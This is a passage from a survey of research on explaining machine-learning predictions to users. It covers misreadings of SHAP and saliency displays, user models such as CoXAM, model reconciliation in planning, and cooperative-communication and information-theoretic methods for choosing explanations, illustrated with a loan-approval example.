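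Participants did much worse on the statements that the explanations left open. Even with counterfactuals, which had the best result, only 39 per cent recognised that they couldn't tell, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Importance charts did significantly worse than counterfactuals. One of the open statements was that increasing someone's body mass index (BMI) and insulin would raise their predicted risk of diabetes. The chart showed how heavily the predictor relied on each feature, but not the direction of its effect. Participants who misread the chart as showing direction were also more confident than those who recognised its limits.

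Many people believe that a high BMI increases the risk of diabetes, so participants may have answered from this belief rather than from the chart. They may also have been reluctant to answer "cannot infer", and the study does not separate the two explanations. On average, participants gave that answer to about two of the eight questions, although it was correct for four. The chart also had no plus or minus signs, so it gave readers somewhat less information than a SHAP chart would have.

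Signed scores can lead readers to a different mistake. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning, showing them SHAP scores for someone who had applied for a higher credit card limit. All nine correctly identified which features had mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the applicant's result. But four also used the scores to predict what would happen if a feature increased, and three used them to work out what the applicant should change. One reasoned that three features with negative scores must have had low values, which the applicant needed to raise. Bilodeau and colleagues had proved that SHAP scores cannot support this kind of inference in general. Nine people are too few to estimate how common the mistake is, but the interviews revealed the reasoning behind it, which a survey would have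 missed.

Giving participants more explanations did not reliably correct their misreadings. The researchers put the SHAP scores next to a counterfactual explanation and a set of curves showing how the prediction changed with each feature, which together contained the answer to every question. But participants tended to choose the display they found most intuitive and use it for every question. They took another display as confirmation if it seemed to agree, and often ignored it if it didn't. A chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question also left many misreadings in place, because it never told people why the first explanation could not answer their question.

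### Overestimating one's own understanding

People who misread an explanation may still feel that they understand the predictor. Psychologists call a similar overconfidence about everyday devices the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original experiments, published by Rozenblit and Keil in 2002, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion among users of SHAP. They built a table of 16 loan requests, each with a default risk predicted from seven features by a combination of 100 decision trees. Features that had raised the predicted risk were shaded red and those that had lowered it blue, and users could hover over a cell to see its exact score. They could also load new requests or enter an imaginary applicant. A moderator guided 40 people recruited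 at a university through the study, while 107 crowd workers did it alone. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage.

| Stage | Moderated group (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without scores | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After explaining the predictor in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
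| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions about the predictor's output for new applicants. The moderated group got an average of 2.85 right and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing.

The moderated group showed the illusion in its original form, because their ratings of their own understanding fell when they had to explain the predictor. The evidence from the crowd workers is weaker, because their ratings hardly changed until they learned how badly they had done, and bad results would lower most people's ratings of themselves. Every group saw SHAP scores before the test, so the study cannot show whether the scores helped. But participants rated their understanding highly before they saw their results, which is a good reason not to judge an explanation by how well people say they understand it.

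Six members of the moderated group thought aloud as they worked. When a score conflicted with something they believed, such as that having fewer dependents reduces the risk, they looked for a memorable rule to explain it. These rules often covered only a few features. One participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk and missed that gender also had an effect. Some participants assumed that a feature must always push the prediction in the same direction, and judged the AI illogical when one didn't.

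### Misjudging the size of a score

Readers can misjudge even how large a score is. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from English reviews. Red shading supposedly showed how important each word had been to a model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Participants rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it had been to the model. The researchers had assigned the shading at random to separate its effect from that of the words themselves.

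The shading had by far the largest influence on the ratings, as it should. But longer words also got higher ratings, up to a length of about eight letters, probably because their coloured area was larger. A word got a lower rating if the sentence was long or if other words in it were darker. Ratings also rose gradually during the session.

Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly rated how important the word would be to them instead of what they were asked to rate. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would matter.

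Schuff and colleagues repeated the study twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The effect of a word's positive or negative meaning was significant in the first study but not in the third, and they did not test it in the German study. The evidence that readers mix in their own opinions is therefore weaker than the evidence that the size of the coloured area misleads them.

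### Simulating how people use rules and weights

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, built a computer model of the steps people take when they use an explanation. They compared two ways of approximating a predictor. The first gives a weight for each feature, which the reader multiplies by the feature's value to get that feature's contribution. The second gives rules as a small decision tree. Unlike SHAP scores, the weights describe the predictor as a whole, but readers of either weights or SHAP scores have to combine contributions from several features.

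The researchers first listened to 24 students thinking aloud and identified seven strategies. Among the students who had the weights, some did rough multiplication and addition with them, while others ignored the exact numbers and went by a general impression of how strongly each feature counted for or against an output. When asked to change one feature so that the output changed, some students repeated a change they had made earlier.

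The resulting model, CoXAM, simulates a user who chooses among these strategies. It gives each strategy $s$ a value:

$$V(s)=U(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[T(s)]$$

Here $U(s)$ is the probability that the strategy leads to a correct answer, $T(s)$ is the time it takes, and $\gamma$ is how much the user minds spending time. The simulated user also has a limited memory and recalls a weight or rule more easily after using it often or recently. In the strategy based on general impressions, the simulated user replaces the displayed weight with a personal estimate, drawn at random from a normal distribution. The mean starts at +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the weight, and shifts as the user gets feedback.

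Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 340 people online with predictors of wine quality and of whether mushrooms are edible. Participants predicted the output in 40 cases and tried to change it in another 40, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. Neither rules nor weights worked better overall. With the explanation in view, people predicted the mushroom outputs better with rules (79 per cent correct) than with weights (66 per cent). From memory, they predicted the wine outputs better with weights (72 per cent) than with rules (64 per cent).

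Hiding the rules made people's predictions significantly worse, but hiding the weights did not. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to remember. Alternatively, people may have hardly used the exact weights when they could see them. The simulations partly support this for wine, where general impressions led to the right answer 73 per cent of the time and rough arithmetic only 48 per cent. The arithmetic was easier for mushrooms, and there it did better than general impressions.

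Across the experimental conditions, CoXAM's accuracy correlated with people's accuracy at 0.91 for predicting outputs and 0.72 for changing them. The researchers fitted its parameters to each participant's answers in the same trials, so these figures measure how well it fits those participants, not how well it would predict new people's answers. The participants were probably also more accurate than ordinary users would be, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed basic questions about the displays.

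CoXAM represents how individuals differ in memory and effort, which Yang and colleagues' model leaves out. But CoXAM does not represent what people already believe about wine or mushrooms. In the study with students, the researchers called the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" to limit the influence of prior knowledge. A user model for a bank would probably need to include both these individual differences and people's prior beliefs.

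### Which problems need a user model

Some of these problems have solutions that work for everyone. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length, and that correcting the colours for people's typical errors reduced the upward drift in ratings during a session. The colour correction relies on a statistical model of the average reader, but neither solution requires the designer to know anything about the individual reader.

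Instruction can help with misunderstandings about what a score means. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* gives the example of a doctor whose intuitive reading of SHAP scores depends on assumptions about the predictor. A card supplied with the scores lets the doctor check whether those assumptions hold. Tests with feedback may also help. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, 85 per cent of the moderated group and 69 per cent of the crowd workers agreed that the procedure helped them judge their own understanding.

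The second chatbot that Xuan and colleagues built after their 2026 interviews gives users a short lesson when they need one. If a question goes beyond the explanation on the screen, the chatbot says so, explains why and provides an explanation that answers it. In an experiment with 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that importance scores do not support. It must track what the user is trying to find out, which is a very simple user model. Xuan and colleagues decided against listing every limitation at the start because readers would have to work out which ones mattered to them.

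Another option is to adapt explanations to broad types of user. In tests of *ContextualSHAP* (2025), a system that adds generated text to SHAP charts, laypeople found the charts easier to understand with text, and easier still when the text referred to the context. Experts saw little difference between the two kinds of text. But these ratings measure perceived understanding, and people also gave the SHAP table high ratings and then did badly on the test. A person's background also doesn't reliably predict how they will read an explanation. In the 200-person study by Xuan and colleagues, more educated participants gave better answers overall, but people who were better at reading graphs did slightly worse on statements that could be judged from the explanations.

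Some gaps that readers fill with their own beliefs don't require a user model. If developers know that a classifier treats "Mexican" as a kind of food, they can tell every reader. Modelling the reader won't help them discover this. Developers may also need to fix the scores before they model the reader. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, distinguish failures of the system from failures in the user's interpretation, and recommend checking faithfulness before anything else. The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. If a reader sees two loan applicants as similar but the predictor treats them differently, faithful scores may differ sharply between them, and the reader may mistake this for a fault.

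A user model becomes more useful when there are too many facts to mention, or when a faithful explanation is likely to mislead a particular reader. Yang and colleagues suggest using their theory to identify in advance which explanations are likely to succeed. Modelling an average reader was enough for their purposes, probably because most people agree on what a toaster looks like. An average would be less useful to the bank, because Anna and Ben need different facts and a model of their average knowledge would not show which facts each of them needs. Yang, Chromik, Schuff and their colleagues did not tailor explanations to individual participants, so their results cannot show how much a model of each person would add to a clear display and a short lesson.

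## How an explainer can reason about the recipient's beliefs

To tailor explanations to Anna and Ben, an explainer has to represent what each believes and predict what each will conclude from a given statement. Researchers have formalised this task in the logic of belief, robot planning and the psychology of communication. Most of their examples involve wet floors, errands and robots rather than importance scores, but the same reasoning applies to the loan example.

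### Explanation as a change in belief

Shvo and colleagues start with an example of three housemates, Mary, Bob and Tom. One night, rain comes through a hole in their roof and wets the floor. Bob knows about the hole but missed the rain because he sleeps in a windowless room. Tom noticed the rain but doesn't know about the hole because he has just returned from a trip. Mary knows all of this, so in the morning she tells Bob that it rained and tells Tom about the hole.

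In the general definition, a statement $\alpha$ explains a fact $\beta$ for agent $i$ if

$$[\alpha]_i\,(B_i\beta\wedge\neg B_i\bot)$$

Here $B_i$ means "agent $i$ believes", $[\alpha]_i$ means "after agent $i$ revises their beliefs by $\alpha$", and $\bot$ is a contradiction. The statement must lead the agent to believe the fact without making their beliefs inconsistent. Mary cannot observe Bob's beliefs directly, so she has to rely on her own beliefs about what he believes and how he would revise it.

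The word "revises" matters when the recipient is mistaken, because revision allows them to give up the false belief. Older logical definitions instead add the explanation to the agent's existing beliefs and require the result to be consistent. If Bob is sure that it stayed dry all night, "it rained" fails this test. Halpern's definition has the same limitation. If someone wrongly feels certain that the applicant's income is low, K contains no context with a high income, so "income high" cannot be an explanation.

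The definition is also too broad because it has no causal condition. If Mary simply says "the floor is wet", Bob will believe her, so her statement counts as an explanation of why the floor is wet, as does a false story about Tom pouring water on it. Shvo and colleagues suggest preferring explanations that are truthful, minimal and plausible. Truthfulness rules out the story about Tom, but none of the three criteria rules out Mary's statement. The definition better describes what will convince someone, and anyone applying it to a predictor would need to add a causal condition like Halpern's.

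An explainer with a model of the recipient's beliefs can offer an explanation before being asked. Shvo and colleagues define a discrepancy as a proposition that one agent believes and another believes to be false, written $B_i\beta\wedge B_j\neg\beta$. For example, if Mary believes the floor is wet and thinks Bob believes it is dry, she can bring it up herself. To resolve the discrepancy, she only has to say enough for Bob to stop ruling out a wet floor. A bank could similarly look for discrepancies and explain the decisions likely to surprise applicants.

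### When the explainer is wrong about the recipient

Mary's beliefs about Bob are adequate for explaining a fact if the statements she thinks would explain it to him are exactly the ones that would do so. Shvo and colleagues describe three ways her beliefs could be inadequate. Each has a counterpart in the loan example, where Anna knows the rule and knows that the debt is low, but needs to hear about the income.

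| Result | Mary explains the wet floor to Bob | The bank explains the approval to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Too much said | Mary forgets that Bob knows about the hole, and mentions both the rain and the hole | The bank takes Anna for Carla, and mentions both income and debt |
| Too little said | Mary confuses Bob with Tom, and mentions only the hole | The bank takes Anna for Ben, and mentions only the debt |
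| Nothing said | Mary thinks Bob already knows that the floor is wet | The bank thinks Anna already knows both facts |

Telling Anna too much wastes a moment of her attention, while the other two mistakes leave her without the fact she needs. A chart of every feature of the case with its score always shows her more than she needs, but it never leaves out the income. A system that hides features based on a wrong user model can therefore do worse than a system with no user model.

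According to Shvo and colleagues, the explainer can ask the recipient questions, learn a simple model of the recipient, or look for an explanation that works for every set of beliefs the recipient might have. For example, "Income high and debt low" works for Anna, Ben and Carla. The less the explainer knows about the recipient, the longer such an explanation tends to be.

### Correcting the recipient's model

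Researchers in automated planning had already turned a similar idea into algorithms. A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Its model describes the starting situation, the goal, and each action's cost, requirements and effects. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) objected that planners justified their plans entirely in terms of their own models, which it called a "soliloquy". It proposed that a planner should instead correct the person's model until the plan makes sense in it.

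One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. To deliver a block, the robot plans to pick it up, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. Someone who doesn't know about these requirements will think tucking in the arm is a waste of time. It is enough to tell them that the robot can move only with its arm tucked in.

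Let $M^R$ be the robot's model, $M^H$ the person's model of the robot, and $\pi^*$ the robot's plan. $C(\pi^*,M)$ is the cost of the plan according to model $M$, and $C^*_M$ is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes that turns $M^H$ into a model $\widehat M$ in which

$$C(\pi^*,\widehat M)=C^*_{\widehat M}$$

Every change to the person's model must agree with the robot's model, $M^R$. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this restriction, a planner could make its plan look sensible by saying things that are false in its own model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines explanation as an update that makes the robot's best plan the best plan in the person's model too.

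The smallest correction may fail once the person learns more about the robot. The person who has heard about the tucked arm still doesn't know that moving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking in the arm lowers it. If they later learn only the first fact, they will expect the robot to crouch as a separate step, and its plan will look wrong again. Telling them both facts at the start prevents this. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally monotonic explanation, the shortest one that still holds whatever else the person learns about the robot's model.

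The same thing can happen with a loan. Suppose an applicant believes that the bank requires a high income, low debt and a guarantor, and is puzzled to get a loan without one. The smallest correction that explains the approval is that a high income and low debt are enough. But the applicant still doesn't know that a guarantor alone would also be enough, so a later approval for someone with only a guarantor would puzzle them again.

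How much a minimal correction leaves out depends on the task. Chakraborti and colleagues created artificial users by deleting parts of the planner's model. In two of their three test domains, correcting one to three of the ten differences between the user's model and the planner's was enough. In the third, the planner had to correct at least four of the five differences. A task may also have several equally small corrections. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some of them more than others, though the theory treats them as equally good.

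In a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people explain plans this way themselves. They asked students to play a robot in a collapsed building. Each student had to justify 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on it. Most of the explanations from the first group of 12 students corrected every difference between the maps. A second group of 10, asked to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can evidently find the minimal correction when they try, but the first group had little reason to be brief because the maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit.

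### Letting the recipient correct the explainer

These algorithms start with a complete copy of the person's model, which a real robot rarely has. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by treating the person's question as a clue to what they believe. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. A user who asks why it can't grasp the "greenish cup" presumably thinks the robot can see one.

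A language model identifies the object and the action in the question and compares them with the robot's records. It checks whether the records include this kind of object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot currently detects the object, and whether some unmet condition blocks the action. The first mismatch becomes the explanation. For the cup, the robot might answer that it knows about green mugs but doesn't see one.

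The user can also correct the robot. If the robot refuses a task because its records show the microwave as closed, the user can say that the microwave is open, and the robot will change its records. Earlier work on model reconciliation mostly assumed that the person needed correcting. A bank should also be open to correction, because an applicant who is surprised by a refusal may have noticed that the bank has the wrong income on file.

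Besch and colleagues ran the system three times on each of 40 test cases. It always correctly explained why an object was missing, and it correctly identified an unmet condition 79 per cent of the time. Some errors came from obscure labels in the robot's records, such as an IKEA product name for a kitchen cabinet. Adding a short dictionary of such labels raised the 79 per cent figure to 92 per cent. One of the researchers and the language model that had produced the answers both graded them, and their grades agreed closely. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations help users.

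The method detects only the mismatches that a question reveals. It would miss someone's misunderstanding of the bank's rule if their question fit both the right rule and the wrong one.

### Inferring beliefs from questions and silence

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, model an explainer who infers the recipient's beliefs from their questions. In their model, people usually ask "why?" about events they thought unlikely. The explainer considers each set of beliefs the recipient might have, calculates how likely someone with those beliefs would be to ask this question, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each set is. The explainer also treats it as evidence if the recipient saw earlier events and asked nothing.

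In the loan example, suppose that readers assume the worst about any fact they don't know, since this model gives recipients definite beliefs. Suppose also that four types of reader are equally common: those who know both the income and the debt, those who know only the debt (like Anna), those who know only the income (like Ben), and those who know neither (like Carla). Readers who know both facts expect approval and don't ask about it. The others expect a refusal and may ask. A question therefore rules out readers who know both facts, but the person asking is equally likely to be Anna, Ben or Carla, with a probability of 1/3 each.

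The reader's earlier silence can help the explainer tell Anna from Ben and Carla. Suppose the bank had previously raised the applicant's overdraft limit, which it does only for people with low debts, and the reader hadn't asked why. If readers ask about half of the things that surprise them, Anna is twice as likely as Ben or Carla to have stayed silent. Anna's probability rises to 1/2, and Ben's and Carla's fall to 1/4 each. A real reader might also have learned about the debt from the overdraft decision, but the model leaves out such inferences.

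The explainer then chooses a statement $u$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,[V(u)-c(u)])$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how consistently the explainer picks the best option, and the value of the statement is

$$V(u)=\mathbb E_m\Bigl[\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,p\bigl(e_{t'}\mid r(m,u)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$m$ is the recipient's model, $r(m,u)$ is that model after the statement $u$ corrects it, and $e_t$ is the event that prompted the question. A statement is valuable if it makes that event and later ones less surprising, with later events counting for less because $\gamma$ is below 1. The cost $c(u)$ grows with the length of the statement. Each stated fact that the recipient already knows also carries a social cost, because telling people what they know can seem condescending.

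Chandra and colleagues tested the model with 100 people. In each of 15 scenarios, Alice led Bob through a small town to buy him a snack, and Bob asked why they were going that way. Four circumstances could affect the route: a closed street, a closed shop, a bank strike, and whether Alice needed cash. Participants ticked the facts they thought Alice should mention. The researchers then removed parts of the model and compared how well each version fitted the answers.

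| Version of the model | Fit to people's choices ($r^2$) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Assumes that Bob knows of nothing unusual | 0.86 |
| Ignores Bob's future confusion | 0.81 |
| Replaces the social cost with an extra layer of reasoning between speaker and listener | 0.73 |
| Has no social cost | 0.51 |

People clearly avoid telling others what they already know, which supports the complaint about Anna's chart. But inferring Bob's particular beliefs improved the fit by only 0.02 over a fixed assumption about a typical Bob. The experiment was not a hard test of individual modelling, because the model initially gave a high probability to Bob knowing of nothing unusual. The inference did make a difference in one scenario, where Bob had said nothing about an earlier turn that made sense only if the western shop was closed, so participants preferred to tell him that Alice had enough cash.

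The same group is building a tool that explains surprising results in JavaScript. It represents a user's possible misconceptions as faulty versions of the language. When a user asks about a result, the tool searches for a faulty version that would have led them to expect a different result, and then corrects the misconception. A bank could try this with faulty versions of its predictor, such as the additive score that an applicant might wrongly reconstruct from the SHAP scores.

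### What Ben can learn from a fact he already knows

Harding and colleagues also treat explanation as cooperative communication, but they add the recipient's reasoning about the explainer. They begin with a "literal listener", who takes a statement at face value and rules out every situation in which it is false. For a situation $w$ and a statement $m$,

$$P_{L_0}(w\mid m)\propto \text{Prior}(w)\cdot\mathbf 1[m\text{ is true in }w]$$

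The bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. As before, a "because" statement is true only if it cites an actual cause.

Ben knows the rule, that the income is high, and that the bank approved the loan. Three situations fit what he knows. Now someone tells him, "The bank approved the loan because the income is high."

| Debt | Guarantor | Ben's probability before | Is the high income a cause? | Ben's probability after |
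|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 1/3 | Yes | 1/2 |
| Low | Yes | 1/3 | Yes | 1/2 |
| High | Yes | 1/3 | No | 0 |

If the debt were high, the guarantor alone would have secured the loan and the income would have made no difference. Ben can therefore conclude that the debt is low, which he had thought only 2/3 likely. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition would reject this explanation because Ben already knew the fact it cited, even though it informed him. Harding and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which Alice says she is tanned because she was in Rome, and her friend infers that Rome was sunny.

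The explanation "Because the debt is low" would leave Ben with the same two situations, and would state outright what he otherwise has to work out. So the example is a good argument against forbidding explanations that cite known facts, but not a reason to prefer them.

A positive SHAP score does not support the same inference. For an applicant with a high income, high debt and a guarantor, the income did not help cause the approval, but its score is +0.042. In principle, Ben could use the exact score to distinguish this case from those with low debt, where it would be +0.083 with a guarantor and +0.292 without one, but few people could do that calculation from a chart.

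### When an explanation is useful

The next agent in the theory is a speaker, who predicts how the literal listener will react and chooses what to say accordingly:

$$P_S(m\mid w)\propto\exp\bigl(\beta_S\,[U_S(m,w)-\text{Cost}(m)]\bigr)$$

$U_S(m,w)$ is the reward that the listener can expect in situation $w$ after acting on the statement, and $\beta_S$ sets how reliably the speaker chooses the best one. A "pragmatic listener" then considers why the speaker chose this statement over the alternatives:

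$$P_L(w\mid m)\propto\text{Prior}(w)\cdot P_S(m\mid w)$$

Harding and colleagues illustrate this second step with Bob, who arrives late to meet Charlie and finds him cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. Alice has time to name only one cause and says, "Because you were late." The literal meaning is not new to Bob, but Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so he can infer that he need not apologise for forgetting it.

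There is some evidence that people draw conclusions of this kind. Harding and colleagues cite experiments by Kirfel and others in which people heard which of two causes an explainer chose to mention. Those who knew which cause was more usual could infer whether both causes were necessary or either would have been enough.

The goodness of an explanation is the improvement in the listener's reward:

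$$\text{Goodness}(m,w)=\sum_a\pi_L(a\mid m)\,R(a,w)-\sum_a\pi_{\text{Prior}}(a)\,R(a,w)$$

Here $R(a,w)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $w$. The two $\pi$ terms are the probabilities that the listener chooses the action with and without the explanation.

Suppose Ben is deciding whether to recommend a second loan to the applicant. The recommendation is worth 1 if the debt is low and −3 if it is high, and making no recommendation is worth 0. Before the explanation, recommending the loan has an expected value of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−3) = −1/3, so Ben doesn't recommend it. Afterwards, he is sure that the debt is low, so he recommends the loan and gains 1, which gives the explanation a goodness of 1. If recommending the loan when the debt is high were worth −1 instead of −3, Ben would have recommended it anyway, and the same explanation would have a goodness of 0.

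Considering the recipient's decisions helps when K alone does not determine what to say. In Harding and colleagues' example of the house fire, a thatched roof and a drought were both causes, and naming either would rule out the same share of the possibilities Bob considers. If Bob has a thatched roof himself and is wondering whether to replace it, the explainer should name the roof.

When the explainer doesn't know the recipient's goals, Harding and colleagues suggest assuming a "manipulation game". The recipient picks one variable to change and scores according to how often that change would alter the outcome across all possible cases. In the loan example, changing whether someone has a guarantor alters the decision for 3/4 of applicants, while changing either income or debt alone alters it for 1/4.

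This default suits people who don't know the rule, but not Carla. She can already work out from the rule that the guarantor is the best choice, so learning about this applicant's income and debt cannot improve her score. The facts that make up her full explanation under Halpern's definition have a goodness of 0. Many people who ask about a particular decision probably want to understand that decision, and the explainer would need a different reward to represent that goal.

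### Kindness, and whether recipients do better

An explainer who models feelings as well as beliefs may decide to say less. In *Empathy in Explanation*, Collins, Chandra and colleagues (2025) asked people to play a doctor whose patient was dying of a disease. A virus, heavy drinking in youth, or both could have caused it. Some patients were at peace with their past choices, and others were prone to regret. The researchers recruited 125 people and excluded the answers of 25 who failed a quiz about the causes.

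About half of the participants said they had taken the patient's temperament into account. This group told patients about both factors 57 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the rest. When an insecure patient had both the virus and a history of heavy drinking, they tended to mention only the virus. A model with a penalty for causing regret fitted this group's choices well ($r^2$ = 0.84), and $r^2$ fell to 0.58 when the penalty was removed. When the researchers replaced alcohol with milk, which people are less likely to regret drinking, removing the penalty made much less difference (0.76 against 0.70).

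Every statement available to the doctor was true, but mentioning only the virus could still leave the patient with a false belief about the drinking. The model penalizes this, and the fitted penalty was lower for the tactful group. Leaving out the drinking may be kind to a dying patient, but a bank that spared applicants' feelings in the same way would be hiding the reasons they most need to hear. Participants gave nearly the same answers whether the disease required both causes or only one. The researchers suspect that many didn't fully understand the difference, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people use causal structure.

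The snack and doctor experiments measured what people think an explainer should say. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether recipients do better, using directions to hidden treasure. Fifty people each wrote directions for 24 maps, which gave 1,200 explanations. A language model converted each text into guidance for a simulated treasure hunter who could see only nearby squares. Explanations scored well if the hunter reliably found the treasure by a short route and rarely had to reinterpret the text.

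The researchers used these scores to choose a good, a medium and a bad explanation for each map. Another 50 people rated the good ones most helpful and the bad ones least helpful. Then 150 people searched for the treasure with directions, and 50 searched without. Directions shortened the route by about eight steps on average, and each improvement in quality, from bad to medium to good, saved almost four more. By simulating a recipient, an explainer can evidently find explanations that help real people act.

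However, the simulated hunter was not always a good substitute for a person. Fifteen explanations that people rated highly failed in the simulation, and 19 that worked well in the simulation got lower ratings from people. The explanations that only people rated highly were about twice as long and often counted out the steps. Zhou and colleagues also used the same simulated recipient for everyone, without representing what any individual already knew. The results support choosing explanations for a typical recipient, but they do not show how much more an explainer could gain by modelling each recipient individually.

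### The price of modelling another mind

The first drawback is computation time. To find a minimal correction, a planner may have to try every combination of differences between the two models and check each time whether a better plan exists. In one set of test problems, Chakraborti and colleagues needed between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three places, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. Approximate methods can be faster, but they don't guarantee that the plan will look like the best one.

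Chandra and colleagues kept the problem small by allowing only four circumstances. Bob could have any of 16 sets of beliefs, and Alice could confirm, deny or leave out each circumstance, which gave 81 possible statements before the researchers excluded false ones. With 20 yes/no features, the same approach would give about 3.5 billion possible statements. A bank would need to limit both the sets of beliefs and the statements it considered to make the calculation practical.

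These models also rely on the recipient to reason well. Model reconciliation assumes that once people have the right facts, they can find the best plan as well as the planner can. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in chess, where someone may know all the rules and still not see why an expert gave up a queen. Ben's inference is much easier, but he still has to remember the rule, list the three situations and notice that the income is not a cause in one of them. People in Xuan and colleagues' experiments often drew conclusions that an importance chart did not support, so it is safer for an explainer to state that the debt is low than to rely on Ben's inference.

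The hardest requirement to meet is a list of what the recipient might believe. Shvo and colleagues allow beliefs to take any form, so they provide no procedure for finding an explanation. The other models need the list in advance. Harding and colleagues assume that every situation the recipient considers contains the same variables, so the recipient can be unsure how the variables are related but not which variables exist. An applicant who has never heard of guarantors doesn't fit this assumption. It might be most useful to tell them that the bank accepts guarantors, but Harding and colleagues leave explanations that introduce a new variable to future work.

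## Choosing which features to show from a model of the user

The models of cooperative explanation choose among whole statements. Other methods have the smaller task of choosing a few features to show a particular user, whom they represent by a number, a list of features or a small trained model. Some of these methods aim to show features that would give the user new information, while others favour features the user already expects to matter.

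### Maximising what the user learns

Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, treat explaining as a way to make a prediction less surprising. They measure this with mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. An explanation $e$, such as the values of a few features, should carry as much information as possible about the prediction $\hat y$ beyond what the user's background $u$ already provides:

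$$e^*=\arg\max_{e\in\mathcal F} I(e;\hat y\mid u),\qquad I(e;\hat y\mid u)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(\hat y,e\mid u)}{p(\hat y\mid u)\,p(e\mid u)}\right]$$

The set $\mathcal F$ contains the allowed explanations, for example all those with at most $s$ features. If the explanation and the prediction are independent given $u$, the fraction equals 1 and the information is zero.

The background $u$ is a number, and what it represents depends on the case. It could be the user's rough prediction, based on the few features they consider relevant, or a property the user would notice, such as the spacing of the eyes in a photograph of a face.

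To turn the formula into an algorithm, Jung and Nardelli assume that the features follow a normal distribution and that the prediction and the background are both weighted sums of them. The most informative features are then those that leave the least variance in the prediction once $u$ is known. The program collects the features, prediction and background for $m$ cases and solves a regression problem:

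$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl(\hat y^{(i)}-\alpha u^{(i)}-\beta^{T}x^{(i)}\Bigr)^2\quad\text{with at most } s \text{ nonzero entries in }\beta$$

The term $\alpha u$ accounts for what the user could have predicted unaided, so a feature is included only if it helps predict the rest. The explanation consists of the features with nonzero coefficients. Trying every possible set of features takes too long when there are many, so the researchers suggest the Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks most coefficients to zero.

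Their test used an aerial photograph of Helsinki, and the task was to predict the brightness of one pixel from the pixels in two adjacent rectangles. The average brightness of those pixels represented the background of a user who is used to working with images. The results are in an online notebook rather than in the paper. Because the test used a formula in place of a real user, it could not have shown whether the selected pixels help anyone.

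### The loan example, averaged over applicants

Someone who knows the bank's rule but nothing about an applicant gives approval a probability of 5/8, an uncertainty of 0.9544 bits. If they learn that the income is high, the probability rises to 3/4 (0.8113 bits), and if they learn that it is low, the probability falls to 1/2 (1 bit). The two incomes are equally likely, so the average uncertainty after learning the income is 0.9056 bits, a reduction of about 0.049 bits.

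Income is more informative to someone who already knows the debt level. When the debt is high, only the guarantor matters, so income adds no information. When the debt is low, learning the income reduces the uncertainty from 0.8113 bits to an average of 0.5, a gain of 0.3113. Averaged over both debt levels, income provides 0.156 bits of information. The same steps give the other values.

| Feature | Bits for someone who knows nothing about the applicant | Bits for someone who knows the debt level |
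|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.049 | 0.156 |
| Debt | 0.049 | 0 |
| Guarantor | 0.549 | 0.656 |

Debt drops out for users who already know it, as it should. But the guarantor ranks first in both columns, although it had the smallest SHAP score in the original example and played no part in that approval. The rankings differ because mutual information averages over all applicants, half of whom have a guarantor and get the loan for that reason alone, while the SHAP scores describe one applicant without a guarantor.

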